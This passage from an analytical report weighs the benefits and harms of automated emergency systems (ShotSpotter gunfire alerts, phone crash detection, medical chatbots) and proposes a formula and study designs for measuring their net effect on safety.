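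However, their own figures suggest that the alerts may not explain the whole delay. In districts with sensors, the average time to dispatch rose by six seconds with each extra alert in a day. A typical district had six alerts a day, which would add 36 seconds, or a little over half of the one-minute delay. Even six seconds may overstate the effect of each alert, since a day with more gunfire probably has more of other kinds of violence too.

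### What the alerts achieve

ShotSpotter gets police to gunfire sooner. In Kansas City, Missouri, alerts arrived an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident, according to Piza (2024) in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*. In Chicago, police responded in an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds when they had only an alert and 10 minutes 48 seconds when they had only a 911 call, according to police figures reported by Clauss in *The Rundown*. A person with a gunshot wound could bleed to death in the extra time. Officers also stopped closer to the scene, because a microphone network can locate a shot better than a frightened person who only heard it.

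Piza's team also found that police recovered more guns in both cities. But the police did not solve a larger share of shootings in either city, and the number of people shot did not fall.

The alerts matter most when nobody calls 911, because police might not otherwise respond. According to Chicago's records, police received more than 33,000 alerts between January and 22 September 2024, about three-quarters of them without a 911 call. VerBruggen reports that officers gave first aid to gunshot victims after 160 alerts, and that nobody had called 911 in eight of those cases. If three officers spent 20 minutes on each of the roughly 25,000 alerts without a call, that comes to about 3,000 officer-hours for each of the eight victims. Officers also recovered about 100 guns and made about 100 arrests after these alerts.

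The pattern was similar in Durham, North Carolina, which tried the system for a year. Of 52 incidents in which someone was shot, 50 led to a 911 call and only 26 to an alert, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*. In Chicago, the sensors produced no alert for more than 100 fatal and nearly 400 non-fatal shootings in their coverage area in 2023, Type Investigations (2024) found.

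SoundThinking cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate of a much larger benefit, about 85 lives saved a year in the city. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. After the system went live, the share of shooting victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the side with sensors. That difference amounts to about 85 deaths across the 2,124 shootings in covered areas in 2023.

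If that is right, the lives saved could easily outweigh a one-minute delay for everyone else. But the Crime Lab itself put the odds at only about three in four, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Officers were giving first aid after alerts to about 220 victims a year, so the system would have had to save nearly two in five of them, unless it also saved people whom only paramedics treated. Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, according to WTTW News, though police who arrived sooner could have made a scene safe for them sooner. A study that VerBruggen cites, using data up to 2019, found that each of 14 Chicago districts had somewhere between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more fatal shootings in total than expected. Even the best end of that range is only about ten fewer deaths across all 14.

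### Whether residents stop calling about gunfire

People who know that microphones are set up to detect gunfire may rely on them instead of calling. That displacement would matter because the microphones can only report the shot, whereas a caller can also say that someone has been hit, describe a car or stay with the victim.

The evidence differs between cities. Piza found that the number of 911 calls did not change in Chicago, but that calls about shots fired fell in Kansas City. VerBruggen reports a fall in St. Louis as well.

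In Detroit, calls about gunshots dropped by 47% in the areas that got sensors in 2021 and returned to their previous level after about a year, Divya Ramjee and Tian An Wong, two of the researchers who studied the city's first deployment, told The Conversation (2026). The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026) gives the drop in the same study as 42.1% and attributes it to a decline in reporting, not in shootings. That is plausible, since a real fall in gunfire would be less likely to start when the sensors were installed and reverse about a year later. People may have trusted the system at first and then gone back to calling.

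Another Detroit study, by Davis and colleagues, found that gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%, which seems to contradict this. But the study probably counted the alerts themselves, since Detroit's public records of 911 calls include entries that ShotSpotter created. The total can therefore rise steeply while residents call less. Neither study found that the police got to scenes any faster.

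The City of Detroit (2022) argued for ShotSpotter by noting that only 711 of its 7,503 alerts between March 2021 and August 2022 had a matching 911 call, which the city took as proof that residents were not reporting gunfire. But the count began when the sensors did, so it doesn't measure how many of those residents would have called before. SoundThinking similarly argues that because 911 calls in Pittsburgh have halved since the system began, ShotSpotter is now the only source of reports for half of the gunfire that people used to call about. Calls may have fallen because the sensors led residents to stop calling, in which case the system is partly filling a gap it created, or because gunfire declined, in which case there may be no gap. A before-and-after figure from one city can't distinguish these causes.

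### Sending fewer officers to weaker alerts

A city can keep the sensors and still limit the delay to other callers. Durham's pilot added about 2.3 deployments a day and raised second-priority deployments across the city by about 2%. The median response time in the pilot area fell by 1.2 minutes compared with the rest of the city. Durham's sensors covered three square miles, and the city ranked alerts one level below the most urgent calls. Chicago gave an alert about one unexplained bang the same priority as a call from someone watching an assault.

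Durham's evaluators suggested going further and giving lower priority to alerts of one or two shots with no 911 call. Columbus, Ohio, starts all alerts at second priority and raises them to the top if a caller reports that someone has been shot. Both approaches lose some of the 93-second head start. They would also delay help for the few victims nobody calls about, so a city should check how many it has before adopting either. Chicago had eight in nearly nine months.

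### Crash calls from phones and watches

Automatic crash calls mostly take up call-takers' time rather than officers'. Since September 2022, newer iPhones and Apple Watches have been able to detect a severe car crash and call 911 if the owner does not respond to a countdown. A skier's fall can trigger the same feature. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, which has several ski resorts, received 185 automatic crash calls between 13 and 22 January. Nearly all such calls from ski areas were false.

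If each took three minutes to resolve, the 185 calls took up just over nine hours in ten days. That is far less than the 75 hours a day that ShotSpotter alerts took up in Chicago, but the calls came in bunches when the slopes were busy, and the centre had only a handful of people on duty. Staff sometimes had to put other callers on hold. They could resolve most of the calls by phoning back, but a skier may not hear a phone deep in a jacket, and a call-taker could not tell that silence from the silence of someone unconscious in a wrecked car.

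The same feature has brought help to people who had no other way to get it. In December 2022 a car carrying two people went off a mountain road in California's Angeles National Forest and fell about 300 feet into a canyon with no mobile signal. An iPhone detected the crash and connected them to help by satellite, and a sheriff's helicopter lifted them out. False calls from ski areas are easy to reduce without losing rescues like this one, because cars don't crash on ski runs. When a call centre receives a crash alert from the middle of a slope, it can ask the ski patrol to look for an injured skier and keep its ambulance available for road crashes.

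## Measuring the net effect on safety

The same phone feature that brought a helicopter to a California canyon kept call-takers in Colorado busy with calls triggered by skiers' falls. Judging such a system requires comparing the harm it prevents with the harm it causes, including harm to people who never use it. The calculation is simple, but most of the numbers are hard to get.

### A formula for the net effect

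Over a given period,

change in harms = N × [d(hA − hH) + g(hA − h0) + r × c]

where

- N is the number of emergencies;
- d is the share in which the system displaces the human channel;
- g is the share in which the system reaches someone who would otherwise have had no help;
- r is the share in which people still use the human channel;
- hA, hH and h0 are the risks of serious harm with the automated system, with the human channel and with no help;
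- c is the change in risk for people who stay with the human channel, for example because they now wait longer.

A negative result means fewer harms. People who get no help either way drop out, because nothing changes for them.

Suppose two regions each have 10,000 emergencies a year. Before the system arrived, 7,000 people in each region used the human channel and 3,000 got no help. The risk of harm is 2% with the human channel (hH = 0.02), 8% with no help (h0 = 0.08) and 5% with the system (hA = 0.05). The first region promotes the system to people who rarely call and uses it to handle routine work for call-takers, so d = 0.10, g = 0.15, r = 0.60 and c = −0.001. The second region steers its existing callers to the system and cuts staff, so d = 0.25, g = 0.05, r = 0.45 and c = +0.002.

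| | First region: people | Change in harms | Second region: people | Change in harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced from the human channel | 1,000 | +30 | 2,500 | +75 |
| Newly reached | 1,500 | −45 | 500 | −15 |
| Still using the human channel | 6,000 | −6 | 4,500 | +9 |
| No help either way | 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | −21 | 10,000 | +69 |

The first region has 21 fewer harms and the second has 69 more, although the system's own risk is 5% in both. To avoid a net increase in harms in the second region, the developer would have to cut that risk to 2.7%, which is close to the risk with a human.

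In this example, each newly reached person offsets one displaced person, because 5% is halfway between 2% and 8%. If the system's risk were 3%, each newly reached person would offset five displaced people. If it were 7%, it would take five newly reached people to offset one displaced person.

The value of c is small, but it applies to the largest group. The first region would lose its whole benefit if c rose to +0.0025, or 2.5 extra harms for every 1,000 people who still use the human channel. That could happen where a system fills a large gap, because many of the people it newly reaches go on to need human staff and can lengthen the queue for everyone else. *The Impact of Digital-First Consultations on Workload in General Practice* models this problem for family doctors. In the model, an online-first service reduced their workload only if fewer than 4% of online contacts were new demand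 and about half of all requests needed just one online contact.

People who call an ambulance on a chatbot's advice belong in d or g, depending on what they would have done without it, and hA includes any delay. People without an emergency are not part of N, but they affect c if the system sends them to hospital or keeps them away.

The risks also have to apply to the same kind of people. Those who call 911 at once are probably sicker on average than those who ask a chatbot, so chatbot users could come to less harm even if the chatbot gave worse help. So hH should be the risk that the displaced people would have faced if they had called.

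### A trial of three chatbots

A system's risk depends on both its advice and what people do with that advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two can differ. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants imagined being the patient at home, chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

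Three doctors agreed on the right action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that fitted the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, for most people a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations.

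| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% in every group | under 44.2% in every group |
| People using their usual methods | more often than people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of chatbot users named one, just under half of the control group did. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

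Users often left out information the models needed, and many failed to pick up correct suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full text, partly because of these omissions. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with only part of the necessary information, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Users' final answers were right 39% of the time, so users were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

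Two participants asked the same model about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic sign of such a bleed. The first still described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which should have been enough for an urgent referral. A nurse on the phone would probably have asked how the headache began.

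Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing an action, and did not predict at all which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

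The trial's main limitation for the formula is its comparison group. Most people in that group searched the web, so the trial compares chatbots with a search engine and provides no estimate of hH. Participants were also paid £2.25 to make decisions about imaginary illnesses, whereas someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs, and the overall accuracy figure counts an unnecessary appointment for the cold the same as a missed clot. With 600 responses in each group, the trial could easily have failed to detect a true difference of about five percentage points in how often participants chose the right action.

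### Trials with newer systems

Current models are much more capable than the three tested in that trial. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher exam scores will automatically help users, but a chatbot that asks better questions could solve part of the problem they found.

A much larger trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), supports this. In it, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, some from a standard medical list and some chosen by the model. The researchers counted the agent as correct if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant had received from a clinician. The versions that asked questions were 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.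 The source of the questions made no significant difference.

These participants had real symptoms, which is a large advance on imaginary ones. However, only 1,228 (9%) reported a diagnosis from a clinician, so the trial provides no measure of accuracy for the people who matter most for displacement, those who stayed at home and never saw a clinician. It also had no group without an agent, and it measured diagnoses, not whether people went to hospital in time. The researchers work for Google, which owns Fitbit and made the underlying model. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than the models most people use now.

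An earlier experiment suggests that software can improve decisions if it gives clear advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms and asked how urgent it was. Participants then saw an assessment by either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that works through a structured list of questions, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. The experiment took place in March 2024. Participants saw a finished page of results instead of having a conversation, and the researchers had already entered the symptoms, so participants could not make mistakes entering them.

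Results from a larger trial could help. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, describes a trial comparing a chatbot with ordinary web search, with 6,360 participants. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public. There also seems to be no published trial that compares the latest models with people's usual methods and reports what people do in an emergency.

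Such trials are getting harder to interpret because "usual methods" now often include AI. When Bean and colleagues collected their data, few search engines put an AI summary above the results. A control group today would get AI answers without asking for them, so the two groups may have similar outcomes because they are using similar systems.

### What each design can estimate

No single study can supply every term in the formula.

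| Design | What it can estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases (vignettes) | Whether the advice is right when the system has the facts | What users say, and what they do next |
| Simulated users | Whether the system asks the right questions | How real people behave |
| Trial against usual methods | The effect on people's decisions | d and g, because researchers decide who uses the system |
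| Random invitations to use the system | d, g and the effect on people who use it because of the invitation | c, because both groups share the same call-takers |
| Staggered rollout by area | The total effect, including c | How much each term contributes |
| Linked call and hospital records | Missed emergencies, delays and outcomes | What would have happened otherwise |

Vignette tests are cheap to run, and developers can repeat them with every new version of a model. Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health this way. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses the same cases to check whether a model misses emergencies because it can't tell them from other cases or because it sets its cut-off for emergency care too high. The researchers ask a model how likely the patient is to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. From the two answers they work out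 the model's cost ratio, which is how heavily it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to hospital. They then instruct the model to use a different ratio and check whether its decisions change. A model that rates the danger correctly but sets its cut-off too high may need only a new instruction, whereas one that can't tell the cases apart needs replacing.

A vignette that includes all the relevant details can't test whether a system notices missing information. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of triage tests, the system should probably respond to a vague description by asking a question. If the person then reports weakness on one side, they need emergency care at once, but if they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly, brief self-care advice might be enough.

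Even with complete case descriptions, language models judge urgency only modestly better than laypeople. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models were correct 58 to 76% of the time, compared with 47 to 62% for laypeople. Symptom-checker apps ranged from 12 to 90%, so their average accuracy is a poor guide to any one app.

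Simulated users can test follow-up questions, but they are easier to deal with than a frightened person typing with one hand. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 AI simulators on the same tasks and finds that the systems under test had higher success rates with the simulators. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users write longer and more readable messages than real people, make fewer grammar mistakes and give more positive feedback.

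Simulation is most useful for finding faults before anyone gets hurt. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients built from real conversations with medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. It reports that testing with them reduces the number of failures that reach real users but does not remove the need for live monitoring. Scoring also caused problems. When one chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care, the evaluators marked the referral as one level too low, and the clinical lead called it a miss.

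The comparison group determines which term a trial can help estimate. The Tessa trial used a waiting list, so it can help estimate hA − h0 but not hA − hH. Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, tested an app's safety with patients who had come to an emergency centre. Because their illnesses were real, this is a better test of under-triage than vignettes. But every patient had already reached human help, so the sample could not include anyone whom an app had persuaded to stay at home.

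### Random invitations and the shares d and g

Researchers can't ethically forbid people in an emergency to call 911, but they can randomly invite some people to use a system and leave everyone free to do as they like. Suppose a health insurer invites half of its members to install a triage app, and later finds out what members with confirmed emergencies did first:

| | Not invited | Invited |
|---|---|---|
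| Went first to the human channel | 70% | 62% |
| Went first to the app | 5% | 25% |
| Got no help | 25% | 13% |
| Came to serious harm | 3.65% | 3.53% |

The invitation raised use of the app by 20 percentage points. Eight of those points were people who would otherwise have used the human channel, and 12 were people who would have had no help, so 40% of the added use was displacement and 60% was gap-filling. Under the same three risks as before (2%, 5% and 8%), harm fell by 0.12 percentage points. Dividing that by the 20-point rise in use gives a reduction of 0.6 percentage points, or six fewer harms for every 1,000 people who used the app because of the invitation.

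This reasoning assumes that the invitation changes only people's use of the app. If the letter also listed the signs of a heart attack, that list might itself prompt some people to call an ambulance. The insurer can account for this by sending the other half the same list without the app. The result also applies only to people whom a letter can persuade to use the app, who may differ from those who find a chatbot on their own at two in the morning.

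This study needs far more people to detect a change in harm than to detect a change in where people first seek help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, a study needs roughly 16 × p(1 − p)/δ² people in each, where p is the average rate. Detecting the fall from 70% to 62% in the share of people who go first to the human channel takes about 560 emergencies per group. Detecting the fall in harm from 3.65% to 3.53% takes about 385,000. If one member in 100 has an emergency in a year, the insurer would need more than 38 million members in each group.

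A health service can therefore measure d and g with a study of ordinary size, even when it cannot measure the change in deaths directly. It can then combine them with risk estimates from other sources. The result is less certain than a direct count of harms, but it could show early on that a system is mostly taking people from the human channel.

Where researchers cannot randomise invitations, hospitals could ask every patient with a confirmed heart attack or stroke what they did first and, if they asked a chatbot, what they would have done without it. Because the survey starts from confirmed emergencies, it would also include people whose chatbot failed to identify the emergency. However, people who have just survived a heart attack may exaggerate how quickly they would have called for help. The survey would also miss anyone who died at home, so researchers would also need death records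 and interviews with relatives.

It is better to ask about intentions before giving advice than after. Cotte and colleagues evaluated how patients' intentions and actual care changed after they used an AI symptom checker (reported in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*). A chatbot company could ask a small random sample of users at the start what they would do if the chatbot were unavailable. It should skip the question when the first message contains a sign of danger, since a few seconds might matter, and estimate d and g for those cases another way.

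Chatbot outages provide a further check. If emergency calls about chest pain rise while a popular chatbot is down, some people normally use it instead of calling. One outage at one call centre would show little, because a centre that normally gets 100 such calls in that time will often get 90 or 110 by chance. Researchers would need to pool data from many centres and outages, excluding any outage that also affected phone lines.

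### Rollouts by area

Randomly inviting some people within an area to use the app can't show whether it harms everyone there by flooding the call centre with needless calls. Invited and uninvited people wait in the same queue, so the extra harm falls on both groups and cancels out when they are compared. Measuring it requires comparing whole areas where the app is offered with whole areas where it isn't.

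Chicago installed ShotSpotter in stages, but the city chose its most violent districts for the sensors. A health service could instead randomly choose which areas get a system first. It would need many areas because it would be randomising areas rather than individual calls, so even a million calls from two areas would only compare two places. This design suits a voice agent on a local phone line, but it is much harder to use with a chatbot that becomes available to the whole country on the same day.

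Researchers can still learn from differences in how much people use an automated service. England's NHS 111 is a phone line for urgent medical problems, and in 2017 the health service added a website that uses an algorithm to ask similar questions. In *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had*, Simpson, Jacques and Nicholl (2022) examined call records from 18 areas up to December 2019 and found no detectable fall in calls as online contacts rose. For every 1,000 online contacts, the number of calls that staff triaged was 1.013 times what it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.029).

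This suggests that most people who used the website either would not have phoned without it or phoned as well, but the interval does not rule out displacement. At its lower end, calls fell by 0.4% for every 1,000 online contacts. In a hypothetical area with 50,000 calls over the same period, that would be 200 fewer calls, or one for every five online contacts. Some callers who moved online may also have been replaced by people who found the line less busy, which would hide displacement in the total.

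Over the same period, the number of people told to get an ambulance, by phone or online, rose by 6.7% for every 1,000 online contacts. The extra cases may have been emergencies that nobody would otherwise have reported, or people who didn't need an ambulance. The website seems cautious. In April 2024, 64,754 of 661,987 completed online sessions (10%) ended in advice to get an ambulance, and only 8% in advice on self-care, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. These counts don't show how many people needed the ambulance they were advised to get.

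### Linked records and rare harms

Hospital and ambulance records can show what happened to people after they received advice. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* linked calls to the phone line with emergency department visits from 2013 to 2017. Linking chatbot conversations to hospital records in the same way could identify people who were in intensive care two days after a chatbot told them to wait.

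Linked records can also give a rough idea of h0, the risk with no help. In 2022, callers to NHS 111 hung up before speaking to an adviser on nearly 3.7 million calls, almost 18% of the total. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* examines how soon such callers went to an emergency department. These people wanted help and did not get it from that line. Some will have felt better and others will have gone straight to hospital, so their outcomes probably understate the risk for someone who gets no help at all.

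Deaths are so rare that even a large set of records may contain too few to compare. A study can instead measure something earlier that occurs in every emergency, such as the time from the first symptom to the first contact with a person able to act. If that time has a standard deviation of 120 minutes, the study needs about 2,300 emergencies per group to detect an average delay of ten minutes. Delay is a suitable proxy for harm only where speed is known to matter, as in strokes and heart attacks. The study should also report the longest delays separately, because a system that saves most people five minutes but delays a few by a day could show no change on average.

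Researchers could also start from the deaths. They could take everyone in a region who died of a heart attack at home, find similar people who survived one, and compare the share of each group that had consulted a chatbot first. This would need hundreds of people instead of hundreds of thousands. But people who consulted a chatbot may have had vaguer symptoms, which are dangerous because doctors miss them too, so the researchers would have to match people on symptoms as well as age.

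### Ethics

Bean and colleagues used imaginary patients to avoid putting anyone at risk. They suggest moving towards more realistic tests only after chatbots succeed in scenarios like theirs. This means that the people who matter most, those in real danger, are studied last, while the public is already using the chatbots.

Trials with real patients can protect them by giving every group the emergency number and a direct route to a clinician, but this protection changes what researchers measure. If a clinician watches the conversations and steps in when the chatbot misses a stroke, the patient is safer than an ordinary user would be, and the measured hA is too low. The clinician must still step in, but researchers can record what the chatbot advised beforehand and count the case as a miss whatever happens afterwards.

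Withholding a useful system can also lead to deaths, which is a reason to favour staggered rollouts, where everyone gets the system eventually. If there is only enough staff or money to start in a few places, choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as any other method. Random invitations are even easier to justify, because nobody loses access to anything.

Linking chat logs to medical records is the hardest step to do with consent. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not want a researcher to match that conversation to their hospital admission. An independent body could hold the key that connects the two sets of records and release only totals. Asking everyone's permission is more respectful but makes the results less reliable, since people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

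### A minimum set of measurements

A health service, helpline or call centre that plans to introduce an automated system could get a usable estimate of the system's net effect from the steps below. Some of them have to happen before launch, because nobody can reconstruct later what people did before the system was introduced.

Before launch:

- Find out what about 600 people with confirmed emergencies did first, and how long they took to reach a person able to act. Include people who died.
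- Compare the outcomes of those who used the human channel with those who got no help, allowing for how ill they were. This gives rough values for hH and h0.
- Have ordinary people use the exact version due for launch, with a control group that uses its normal methods. Report the results for emergencies separately from those for colds.
- Record a full year of answer times, abandoned calls and staff on duty, so that seasonal changes don't look like effects of the system.

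After launch:

- Repeat the survey of first contacts in the same places and in similar places without the system. The changes give d and g.
- Count hospital admissions and deaths in the week after the system told someone to wait, and have clinicians judge which of them earlier care might have prevented. Combined with outcomes for the users it sent to human help, this gives hA.
- Track answer times, staffing and outcomes for people who still use the human channel, and compare them with places without the system. This gives c.
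- Count the people without an emergency whom the system sent to human staff, since they are a likely cause of any increase in c.
- Repeat the test with ordinary people whenever the developer changes the model.

The organisation should put the low and high ends of each estimate into the formula. Before launch, it should publish the result that would lead it to withdraw the system. In the second region above, it could reasonably have acted on the survey alone. Of 600 people interviewed after launch, about 150 would have gone to the system instead of a human, and only about 30 would have been newly reached.
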